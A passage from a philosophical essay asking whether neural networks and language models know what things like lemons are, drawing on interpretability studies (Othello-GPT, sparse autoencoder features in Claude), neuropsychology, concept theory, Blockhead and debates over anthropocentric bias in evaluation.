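Near the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares remain, simple local rules may predict legal moves with less computation. So even in this network, some moves may come from a collection of shortcuts rather than a single representation of the board. The network trained on Manhattan street directions had apparently learned something even more fragmented.

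Beckmann and Queloz report that a later study found similar board representations in larger and more recent language models. But an Othello board is easier to keep track of than a kitchen, because it has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and nothing off the board affects the game.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Like the bridge study, research on Othello-GPT found internal states that the network used. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, applied a stricter standard taken from Jerry Fodor and got a less encouraging result. Fodor held that complex concepts have simpler ones as parts, much as a phrase has words. On his view, a thinker can't think WHITE SQUARE without thinking WHITE.

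The researchers drew 18 kinds of picture and gave them invented names. Each kind combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, had ovals with clean edges, arranged horizontally. They ran four tests on five image networks, three of which had already been trained on large image collections.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the name follow the right visual properties? | Yes, about 98% of the time |
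| Can one detector find "horizontal" in combinations it wasn't trained on? | Mostly |
| Can researchers remove the layout and leave shape and edge intact? | Mostly |
| Does removing the layout stop the network from telling apart kinds that differ only in layout? | No, in all five networks |

In the last result, researchers could find and delete information about layout without changing how the networks named the pictures. One explanation is that the networks form a separate state for "dax" as a whole, and the name depends only on that state. Similarly, a network that classifies fruit might have detectable states for YELLOW and SOUR that don't affect what it classifies as a lemon.

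Lovering and Pavlick caution that their method of removal may be to blame. It deleted only the clearest trace of the layout, and when they deleted more, the networks got worse at everything. They also tested 150 people on the names, and the most common answer was right only 63% of the time. People had seen three examples of each kind and the networks a thousand, so the comparison isn't fair. But the study shows that a network can apply names very accurately and still fail a test of how its concepts fit together.

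### Stand-ins for concepts

Freiesleben mentions an image classifier that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It might have seemed to have the concept WOLF when given typical photographs. According to Freiesleben, the philosopher Florian Boge (2023) argues that networks in general learn *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts. These are states that function like a concept in certain contexts without capturing the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts.

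Researchers can test Boge's claim by trying a feature outside its usual contexts. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that responded to a misspelt variable name in Python code. It also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages and to attempts to divide by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. The feature therefore covers a much broader category than snow, and looks like a concept of programming errors. Boge could reply that it might still fail in some other context. But people presumably have proxies too, if a proxy is anything that might fail in some context. If a proxy is instead something that works only in a narrow range of contexts, then being a proxy is a matter of degree, which researchers can measure.

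Freiesleben is less sceptical than Boge. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use. Developers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which wouldn't work if it had learned only coincidental patterns in its training data. But adding noise too faint for people to notice can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The classifier seems to use textures that people ignore.

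His main doubt is whether networks store concepts in single neurons or other small units. In one influential study, researchers matched units with concepts by measuring how much the area of a picture where a unit was active overlapped with the area people had marked as an object. They counted an overlap of 4% as a match, and the examples they showcased reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing the units that seemed important for a class lowered accuracy on that class by only about 8% on average.

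Features found with sparse autoencoders mostly avoid this objection because they are not single neurons. For 82% of the features Templeton and colleagues checked, no neuron had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. Freiesleben's own definition lets any part of a model, or any combination of parts, represent a concept, so a direction that involves thousands of neurons can qualify. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to roughly meet both his conditions.

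### One San Francisco or eleven?

The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds for a subject can depend on the size of its dictionary, which is a problem for treating each feature as a concept. The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained one feature for San Francisco. It split into two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest, each more specific. A lemon feature might likewise split into lemons in recipes, lemons on trees and lemon-scented detergent. All three dictionaries were for the same model, so the number of concepts it has of San Francisco can't depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

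A larger dictionary can reasonably be compared to a larger-scale map, which shows the separate districts of the same city. The single state for San Francisco is then partly a product of the dictionary's size. Even in one dictionary, several features may together represent a concept. The most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks.

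A dictionary can also be incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Among a hundred or more fruits and vegetables, they tended to find features only for those that came up often enough in the training data. A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the information, because several features can identify a thing together. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

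Beckmann and Queloz list further faults. A general feature may fail to respond to a case that a more specific feature covers. For example, a citrus feature may stay inactive for lemons because a lemon feature responds instead. People may also misread what a feature responds to, and some features may be statistical accidents. Researchers have proposed remedies for several of these faults, but they still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find the features that a model really uses.

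### What a model is ready to put into words

More recent work starts from the model's outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures how internal activations affect the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". For example, in a passage about the sour yellow fruit in someone's tea, the lens might pick out LEMON before the word appears.

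Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work like the brain's *global workspace*. In global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is automatic, while a small part becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe and control, unlike the adjustments that keep her upright. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache report that the corresponding representations in the model lie in a band of its middle layers. The theory is about conscious access in people, but a model could have such a workspace without having experiences such as a sour taste.

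The lens has an advantage over sparse autoencoders for studying concepts. It labels an internal state with the words that state makes more likely, whereas people have to guess what an autoencoder's feature stands for. The lens therefore measures information and use together. But it necessarily favours what the model has a word for, so it may miss states like the textures Freiesleben describes.

The claim about flexible use matters more than readiness to say "lemon", since even Brandom's parrot was ready to say "red". If the same state can lead to the word "lemon", a warning about the milk and a choice between two recipes, it does much more of what people use a concept for.

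### Is one unifying state enough?

Suppose researchers found a state in a model that was active for lemons in every language and every photograph, affected the model's answers, and was occasionally active by mistake for something else. Whether the model knew what a lemon was would still depend on what else the state activated. In one model, it might activate "citrus", "sour" and "keep away from milk", while in another it might activate only the word for lemon in the user's language. The second model could label pictures and translate shopping lists, but it couldn't explain anything about lemons. It would have a name for the fruit and a way of recognising it, and perhaps a minimal concept LEMON with almost no conception of what lemons are.

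A single state doesn't seem strictly necessary either. A model with separate features for citrus fruit, yellowness and sourness could pick out lemons, provided it combined them. Claude 3 Sonnet may do the same with the boroughs that had no feature of their own.

Researchers could test this much as the Othello experiments did, by changing whatever in a model links lemons to acid so that it treats the juice as neutral. If the model's knowledge of lemons is connected, it should stop predicting that the juice will curdle milk, stop recommending it for descaling kettles, and perhaps suggest vinegar for the salad dressing instead. If only its answer to "Are lemons acidic?" changes, the model probably has a collection of separate facts about lemons, even if it also has a lemon feature.

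## Do people meet the criteria themselves?

Nobody can switch off the link between lemons and acid in a person's brain to see what else changes. But strokes and dementia sometimes destroy one ability and spare others, which gives some idea of how the abilities are connected. Experiments on healthy adults suggest that people understand ordinary things less well, and agree about them less, than they think.

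### When the abilities come apart

People with *visual agnosia* have trouble recognising things by sight even though their eyes work. In one form of the condition, a patient can describe a lemon's colour and pointed ends, and copy its outline, but can't say what it is. Once he picks it up or smells it, he may know immediately. He can also explain what a lemon is when asked. Clinicians therefore think he still has the knowledge but has trouble getting to it from what he sees. If knowing what a lemon is required recognising one by sight, he wouldn't count as knowing, even though he can explain what a lemon is.

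*Apraxia* affects skilled movement. A patient may name a lemon squeezer and say what it is for, yet hold it the wrong way up, although his hand isn't weak. Clinicians class this as a disorder of action, so they don't seem to treat using a thing as central to knowing what it is. But they often test patients by asking them to mime using a tool, and *Pantomime of tool use* questions whether miming is a good guide to how people handle real tools. A knife can peel an apple or spread butter, so a patient may mime poorly only because he guessed wrong about which action the examiner expected.

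In *semantic dementia*, a progressive disease of the temporal lobes, patients seem to lose the knowledge itself. They speak fluently, but *An update on semantic dementia* explains that they may repeat a word such as "violin" or "caterpillar" with no idea what it means. Adlam and colleagues found that patients did badly on tests of the colours, sounds and uses of things, even early in the disease, and even when the tests didn't require them to name anything or understand words. A loss of words alone should not cause this, and clinicians describe it as a loss of conceptual knowledge.

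The loss is gradual. According to *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words*, patients first can no longer tell similar things apart, and eventually can't place things even in broad categories. *Frontotemporal dementias* gives the example of patients who can name a horse but not a zebra, which they may call a horse or just an animal. A patient might call a lemon an orange and later only a fruit, and it would be hard to say when she stopped knowing what it was.

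Patients' own reports are a poor guide to what they know. *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* includes the case of a 61-year-old woman who told her doctors, "I forget names but I know everything". She had begun to get seasonings and cooking times wrong, and when asked to list animals, she couldn't name any. Her attention and memory had also declined, so lost knowledge may not fully explain her cooking mistakes.

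Doctors also have to ask whether a patient has lost knowledge or just can't access it, much as researchers ask whether a language model lacks a competence or merely performs badly. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes evidence for both. Ten patients made consistent errors with drawings and words, as expected if the information was lost. But another patient performed differently at naming drawings and understanding words, which suggests that some information was still there.

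Jon learned general facts easily but couldn't remember how he had got to the laboratory. Semantic dementia is roughly the reverse. In *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases*, patients did badly on tests of words and non-verbal knowledge but kept their spatial skills and memories of their own lives. Patients like these can presumably still see a lemon's yellow and taste its sourness. If so, having these experiences isn't enough for knowing what a lemon is, though it may be necessary.

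Researchers disagree about why words, pictures and uses fail together. On the *hub-and-spokes* view, separate brain areas store how a lemon looks, tastes and so on, a hub in the front part of the temporal lobes ties these together, and the disease damages the hub. On the rival view, the separate areas are enough without a hub. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) call the question controversial in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*. It would therefore be premature to require a network to have a single unifying state for lemons on the grounds that people have one.

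Clinicians say a patient has lost conceptual knowledge when she fails every kind of test they give her, and that she has a narrower disorder when she fails only one kind. They can make this distinction only because people can show what they know in several ways. A text-only model can respond only to text, so a tester can't compare its answers about the word "lemon" with its response to a picture of a lemon or a real one. The clinicians' practice also can't settle whether such a model could have conceptual knowledge, because their patients originally learned about lemons by seeing, tasting and handling them.

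### Knowing how a zip works

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who had earlier run the raccoon experiment, tested how well people understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
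3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain how they worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Many adults who easily recognise a bicycle draw its chain running round both wheels, which would stop the rider from steering. A cook might feel sure she understood why lemon juice curdles milk until someone asked her to explain it.

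People may overrate themselves partly because they misread the question. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks of a wireless speaker "How does this work?" usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, people asked how well they understand a zip might rate how well they can use one.

The drop in ratings is also an imperfect measure of what people learn about their own knowledge. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports that after explaining helicopters or zips, people also lowered their ratings for speedometers, which they hadn't tried to explain, so some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. In the same research, people also overrated their grasp of familiar film plots, so the illusion may be less specific to mechanisms than Rozenblit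 and Keil thought.

People's explanations are still poor, which is a problem for the view that a concept is a small theory. If having the concept ZIP requires a theory of how zips work, few people have it. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, proposes a weaker view, that people have skeletal expectations about how things of a certain kind work and know how to rely on others for the details. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that scientists' understanding may have similar gaps, so experts may differ from everyone else only in degree.

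People and language models seem to fail the criteria in different ways. The models in the potemkin experiments gave correct definitions and then misapplied them, whereas most people can use a zip but can't explain how it works. The models would therefore do better than people on a written test and worse on a practical one.

### How many ideas of a penguin?

People also differ from one another. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the versions of common concepts among people in the United States. They asked 1,799 people questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each person compared one animal or politician with 36 pairs of others and answered every question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

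The researchers then used a statistical method to sort people into groups that answered alike. Using more groups predicts individual answers better, up to a perfect fit when each person has a separate group, but it also makes the model more complicated. The method balances accuracy against simplicity and allows for people sometimes changing their answers when asked again. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?" The table gives the range across the ten animals and the ten politicians.

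| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of each concept, from similarity questions | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Versions of each concept, from feature questions | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two random people share a version | 14–70% | 13–33% |

Marti and colleagues accounted for versions missing from their samples with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. They calculated that the wider population might have as many as 50 or 66 versions of some concepts, depending on the experiment.

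People were mostly unaware of this. For each similarity question, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most believed they were in the majority.

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between two random people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. The 33% must measure something other than the plain share of matching answers, because when a question has only two possible answers, agreement in a large group can't fall much below half. If 70% choose the whale and 30% the penguin, two random people match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and an even split gives 0.5. The finding that people agree with themselves more than with each other still fits older research. *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (Machery,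 2009) reports that ratings of how typical things are correlate at about 0.5 between people, and at about 0.8 when the same person gives them twice.

The versions that Marti and colleagues call different concepts look more like different conceptions. Like the man with the odd theory about sofas, someone who thinks a penguin is more like a whale than like a chicken is still thinking about penguins. Many of the differences also concern things one needn't know. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided over whether seals are graceful. Someone who finds seals clumsy doesn't know any less about what a seal is, and may just mean something different by "graceful".

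Still, the result matters when researchers compare a network with average human judgements, because few individual people may have the arrangement that the average shows. A network could closely match one large group of people but score badly against the average.

### One thing or several?

Machery thinks that knowledge of a thing is divided even within one person. He proposes that people typically have three separate bodies of information about something like dogs: a prototype, a set of remembered dogs, and a small theory of why dogs are as they are. He thinks people often use the three in different mental processes, whereas psychologists had argued over which one a concept really is.

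Part of his evidence concerns how people extend what they know to new cases. They often go by how similar or typical things are, as prototype and exemplar theories predict, but landscapers, taxonomists and other tree experts often reason about causes instead. Circumstances also seem to matter, since thinking aloud encourages people to rely on theories, while sorting things into an unfamiliar category encourages them to rely on remembered examples.

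One reply is that the prototype, the examples and the theory are parts of one concept. Machery agrees that parts of a concept can conflict, as long as one overrides the other. A woman with no grey hair may not look like a grandmother, but she is one if her daughter has a child. He counts two bodies of information as separate concepts if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person treats neither as overriding the other, or if bringing one to mind doesn't make it easier to bring the other to mind.

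To show that such conflicts occur, Machery cites a study he did with Seppälä. They asked people whether they agreed that "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and that "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". They also asked about a similar pair of sentences on whether whales are fish. Depending on the pair, between 20% and 80% of people agreed with both sentences. Machery suggests that people's theory of tomatoes makes one sentence seem true and their prototype makes the other seem true.

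This is weak evidence for two concepts of a tomato. "Fruit" has a botanical meaning and a culinary one, so people may have a single concept TOMATO and two concepts of fruit. The phrase "in a sense" also encourages people to look for a second meaning. Machery himself describes the evidence as tentative.

He concludes that psychologists should probably stop using the word "concept". Scientists find it useful to group things that share many properties for a common reason, as samples of water do because of their molecules. If prototypes, remembered examples and theories have little in common, there won't be much to discover about concepts in general. Harnad (2010), who posed the symbol grounding problem, agrees. He would replace concepts with the abilities to detect categories through the senses and to combine their names to describe further categories.

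Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, argues that Machery's evidence shows at most that there are several kinds of concept. Virtel, in *A Response to Machery's Response*, says that he and Gualtiero Piccinini found too little evidence that people use prototypes and remembered examples in different processes. If they are right, Machery's original argument for dropping the word "concept" fails.

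*How to cut a concept?* (2010) finds a tension between Machery's two main claims. He holds that only the separate types of concept are worth generalising about, but also that several types can serve the same ability, such as sorting things into categories. If they do the same job, that may be a reason to study them together. Screws and glue have little in common physically, but a carpenter has good reason to compare them as ways of holding a shelf together.

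*Unity amidst heterogeneity in theories of concepts* (2010) suggests separating what makes something a particular concept from the mental structures and processes that go with it. On Shea's account, LEMON could be one label that gives access to a prototype, memories of particular lemons and a theory. Machery could accept much of this, because he thinks that philosophers and psychologists use "concept" for different things. Philosophers mean whatever allows a person to have thoughts about lemons at all. Machery means the information a person uses by default when thinking about lemons, which is close to a conception. His argument therefore implies that a person's conception of lemons may have several separate parts, but not that the concept LEMON does.

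### Holding machines to the same standard

If human knowledge of lemons comes in several kinds, "the same kind as ours" could mean any of them. One machine might have a prototype of a lemon like a shopper's but no theory of why lemons are sour. Another might reason about the ancestry of lemons like a botanist but judge which fruits are typical in ways most people would find odd. Each would share something with people, so calling only one of them humanlike would be arbitrary unless we said which human ability we meant.

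The findings also limit how critics can use a demanding criterion. If knowing what a zip is requires being able to explain its mechanism, then most people don't know what zips are. A critic who applies this criterion to machines can't exempt people just because they are people, so she must either accept that conclusion or weaken the criterion.

But a defender of machines can't excuse every failure by finding a person who fails in the same way. People with advanced semantic dementia also fail, and clinicians say they have lost their knowledge of what things are. What a failure shows depends on what else the person can do. The man with agnosia can pick up the lemon, and a person who can't explain a zip can usually take one apart to see how it works. When a machine fails the same test, a tester needs to find out whether it has a similar fallback.

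## When does a criterion beg the question?

A tester can hold people and machines to the same standard and still assume the answer. Suppose she says that nobody can know what a lemon is without having had human parents. She could apply this rule quite impartially, and every person would pass and every machine would fail. Her argument would go like this:

1. Anything that knows what a lemon is meets condition C.
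2. This machine doesn't meet condition C.
3. So this machine doesn't know what a lemon is.

Suppose someone argues that knowing what a lemon is requires meeting some criterion C, that a machine doesn't meet C, and that the machine therefore doesn't know what a lemon is. The conclusion follows whatever C is, which isn't a fault, since the premises of every valid argument guarantee its conclusion. The problem arises if the only reason for believing the first premise is that people know what lemons are and people meet C, because the same reasoning would work if C were having warm blood. A defender of machines can make the opposite mistake by claiming that anything meeting C knows what a lemon is, when her only reason is that her favourite machine meets C and, in her opinion, obviously knows.

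A criterion begs the question when its only support is that people satisfy it, or that the system under test does. Its defenders need a further reason, such as what goes wrong when the criterion isn't met. For example, a cook who doesn't know that lemon juice is acidic is likely to curdle the milk, whether the cook is a person or a robot. A criterion that begs the question may still be true, but people who haven't already made up their minds have been given no reason to accept it.

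A question-begging criterion is easier to notice when it counts against people. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) imagine aliens with perfect recall who discover that people can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago and conclude that people have no minds.

### Human bodies and human mistakes

Dreyfus required a body because he thought a program without one couldn't determine which of its facts mattered. This is disputable, but it applies to any thinker, and any body that gave a machine needs of its own might meet the requirement. Someone who insists on human hands or living cells has to explain what these contribute.

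Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that if we define an ability as requiring a biological body, no experiment could show that a language model has it. They recommend comparing what systems compute and how, leaving aside what they are made of. This approach isn't completely neutral either, because a comparison that leaves out the material can't test Searle's view that the causal powers of the brain matter.

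The demand that a machine's mistakes be human-like is weaker. A machine that mistakes lemon-shaped soap for a lemon is equally wrong whether or not people often do the same. The argument about potemkin understanding shows at most that an exam designed for people can miss unfamiliar mistakes. These are a practical worry because they are hard to anticipate, but that is a reason to test machines more widely.

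Some odd answers aren't clearly mistakes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses a picture of a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. People call it a teapot, while many image networks call it a golf ball. Firestone compares this to two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one saying "man" and the other "marble".

### "It only predicts the next word"

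Another argument against language models starts from how engineers train them. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) gives the example of Murray Shanahan's claim about the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is". He holds that a user who types this is really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the patterns in the training text, so we shouldn't say that the model knows any geography.

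This is an example of the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner point out that it ignores the later training that rewards models for things other than predicting text. Even without that training, a system can do more than pursue the objective that shaped it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that a cook making lemonade is only trying to leave descendants. Van Dijk adds that models come to represent the grammatical structure of sentences because this helps them predict words, although nobody trained them directly to do so.

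Cappelen and Dever make a similar complaint about the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also consider a more careful critic, who says that text prediction explains everything the model does. They ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions. If it does, the critic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed that they don't.

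The critic can escape this dilemma by saying that he wants to explain only the strings of words the machine produces, and that he can do so without mentioning understanding. Describing the output this way leaves open whether the machine understands. But he then needs to show that an explanation in terms of prediction rules out one in terms of knowledge. A complete account of a cook's brain cells could presumably explain all her movements, and nobody would conclude from it that she doesn't know what a lemon is.

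None of this shows that models do know. If researchers looked inside a model and found only statistics about which words follow which, the critic would have a good case. But that case would rest on evidence from the trained network rather than on a redescription of its training.

### A machine that looks everything up

Criteria can also beg the question in a machine's favour. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as *Blockhead*, that stores every possible sensible conversation. When someone types a remark, it looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply. It would answer every question about lemons as well as a botanist, but few people would say it knew what a lemon was.

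Nobody could build a lookup table with an answer to every possible question. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a billion made sense, the sensible strings would far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). This is partly why written exams work for people. A student can't have memorised an answer to every possible question, so good answers are evidence that she worked some of them out. Anyone who treats the same answers as proof that a machine worked some of them out is assuming that it didn't get them in some other way.

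In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) list five assumptions that researchers carry over from people to language models, including the use of benchmarks meant for people. Such a benchmark can make a model look better or worse than it is.

Language models aren't literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that wasn't in it. A more sophisticated sceptic says that models fill in the gaps between memorised examples and fail when a question is unlike any of them. Small changes in wording sometimes make a model's performance collapse, which is some evidence for this view. A tester can respond by asking about cases far from anything in the training text.

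It is harder to say what Blockhead lacks. In an earlier version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply the table to new sums. That is a good objection to any table someone could actually make, but not to Blockhead, whose database already contains every case. To rule Blockhead out, we have to appeal to how it produces its answers.

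One reason to care how a system produces its answers doesn't depend on how people think. If someone changed Blockhead's stored reply to "Are lemons acidic?", its replies about milk and kettles would stay the same. Adding information about a new lemon hybrid would require somebody to rewrite an astronomical number of entries. A system that works out its answers from connected information needs far less storage, and adding one new fact can change many of its answers.

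A criterion based on a network's internals can still beg the question. If a researcher counts any feature that responds to lemons as the concept LEMON, she will find the concept in every network with such a feature, but she won't have learned whether those networks have a concept in the disputed sense. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can extract a feature that contributes little to what the network does. The tests of use and error are better because they serve a purpose beyond neural networks. They also distinguish a frog's representation of a fly from the rings of a tree.

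### Blaming the right thing for a failure

Even when the criterion is a good one, a tester can apply it badly. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of *anthropocentric bias*, which is judging machines by human standards without justifying those standards. In *auxiliary oversight*, a tester overlooks the possibility that a model has the competence but that something else made it fail. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three such causes:

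- **An extra task.** Asking a model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English requires it to make a judgement about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences doesn't, and often produces better results.
- **Too little computation.** Millière and Rathkopf ran a model that can take more or fewer internal steps before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With a few steps it favoured "jars", and with more steps it favoured "glow sticks".
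- **Interference.** In the small network that learned to add on a clock, the memorised answers got in the way of the general method until training removed them.

Testers may also give people more help than language models. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

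It is hard to decide which causes count as auxiliary. Language models did worse on a letter puzzle when researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the new puzzle required counting, which the models did badly. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a cause is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes.

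That rule doesn't help much when the criterion itself is in dispute. When a text-only model can't pick the lemon out of a fruit bowl, its lack of a camera is an auxiliary problem only if knowing what a lemon is doesn't include recognising one. We therefore have to settle the criterion before we can classify the failure. A defender who calls every failure auxiliary begs the question just as much as a critic who calls none of them auxiliary.

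The second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that a machine's method can't be general if it differs from ours. The network that did clock addition used angles and cosines, which children don't use, but it still got new sums right. According to Millière and Rathkopf, some linguists define grammatical competence as having the mental machinery they attribute to people, which makes language models incompetent "by fiat".

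### Species-fair tests

Psychologists have long faced similar problems with babies. Firestone explains that in puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if it surprised them. So a baby who keeps dropping her toys may know that things fall, and drop them only because she can't control her hands very well. Firestone recommends making the same allowances for machines, and gives three ways to do it.

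The first is to give the machine human limitations. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image network label a cat as a dog. When researchers tried to fool networks that received pictures through a simulated retina, they had to make larger changes, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also tended to call it a dog.

Testers can also make people work under the machine's limitations. Networks had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as things like "crossword puzzle", but they could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

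People and machines sometimes need different test materials. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain point, when they suddenly can't. Neural networks showed the same sudden drop when the pieces were chosen to suit them. They had seemed to get worse gradually when researchers tested them on pieces chosen to suit people.

Machines can fail even when a test is fair. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone could not attribute this to unfairness in the test. Those networks date from before 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current multimodal models. But it does show that allowing for a machine's limitations doesn't excuse every failure.

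Firestone asks whether machines resemble people, a question he keeps separate from whether they have minds. A fair comparison cannot establish which resemblances matter for knowing what something is.

The human side of the comparison needs checking too. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against *anthropofabulation*, scoring machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. Critics complain, for instance, that networks need far too many examples. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than we usually assume. A child who turns a lemon over in her hands sees it from hundreds of angles, and the comparison depends partly on whether we count those views as one example or hundreds.

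Buckner also argues that people's decisions are as hard to inspect as a network's, which fits the experiments on zips. His argument removes a double standard, but it doesn't show that networks learn as people do, and he doesn't claim it does.

### The precedent of animals

Philosophers debated whether animals have concepts long before they debated whether language models do. Donald Davidson denied that animals without language have beliefs or concepts. He argued that to believe something, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, and that it can get this understanding only by communicating in language.

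Many people find Davidson's requirement too demanding, but it doesn't beg the question against animals. His reason for it has nothing to do with species, and a chatbot might even meet it more easily than a dog would.

Those who argued that animals have concepts also had to avoid assuming that they do. *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (Allen and Hauser, 1991) proposed experiments on how animals behave towards their dead, with the aim of escaping the charge of excessive anthropomorphism. Ants show why experiments are necessary. They carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to a chemical that dead ants give off, and they will carry out a struggling live ant if someone dabs the chemical on it. Someone who had only seen them remove the dead might conclude that they have some concept of death.

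Colin Allen later proposed that we have good reason to credit an animal with a concept of something if it can tell some instances from other things, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and get better as a result. The ants seem not to detect their mistakes, since they keep removing an ant that is plainly moving. A kitchen robot could pass if it sorted lemons from limes, used an acid sensor to discover that it had put a sweet lime in with the lemons, and then sorted more accurately. An ordinary chatbot can accept a correction, but its weights usually don't change during a conversation, so the improvement may last only as long as the correction remains in the text it is processing.

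Observing animals doesn't show that Allen's conditions are the right ones, because choosing them is partly a decision about what to mean by "concept". But the conditions don't mention any species, and there is a reason for each. For example, a creature that can discover it was wrong about a lemon is doing more than reacting to a colour or a smell.

### Starting from what the phrase is for

One could ask why people say that someone knows what a thing is, instead of defending a criterion. Van Dijk argues that we attribute understanding to one another because it lets us predict what people will do without working out what is happening in their brains. He therefore asks when it would be reasonable to treat language models the same way.

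A text-only chatbot can answer questions about lemons but can't bring any home, so whether it counts as knowing what a lemon is could depend on the purpose a tester has in mind. She could choose a purpose that gives the verdict she wants. Requiring her to state it reduces this risk, because others can then see what she has assumed. In people, abilities such as answering questions about lemons and fetching them go together often enough for "knows what a lemon is" to cover them all, but they go together less often in machines.

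This approach also assumes that usefulness for prediction is what matters. The easiest way to predict Blockhead's replies would be to treat it as if it understood, so by this criterion it does understand. A pragmatist could accept this without much embarrassment, since no such machine will ever exist. But someone who thinks that understanding is a fact about what goes on inside a system, whether or not attributing it is useful, will say that the pragmatist is no longer talking about understanding.

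### Dropping the word

Some disputes are merely verbal, meaning the two sides agree on the facts and differ only over how to use a word. David Chalmers recommends testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything.

Suppose a critic and a defender are arguing about whether a chatbot knows what a lemon is, and they agree to stop using "know", "understand" and "concept". They may find they agree about everything else, for example that the chatbot answers most questions about lemons correctly, can't find one in a bowl, and has an internal state that affects what it outputs about them. If so, they can stop arguing. More often they will still disagree about something, such as whether the chatbot would cope with questions about a fruit nobody has written about, which can be tested by experiment, or whether it has any experiences.

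Shea similarly began with examples of human deliberation instead of a definition of "concept", so that he could turn out to be wrong about the features of concepts without changing the subject. Because his examples are human, his approach leaves open how closely a machine would have to resemble them.

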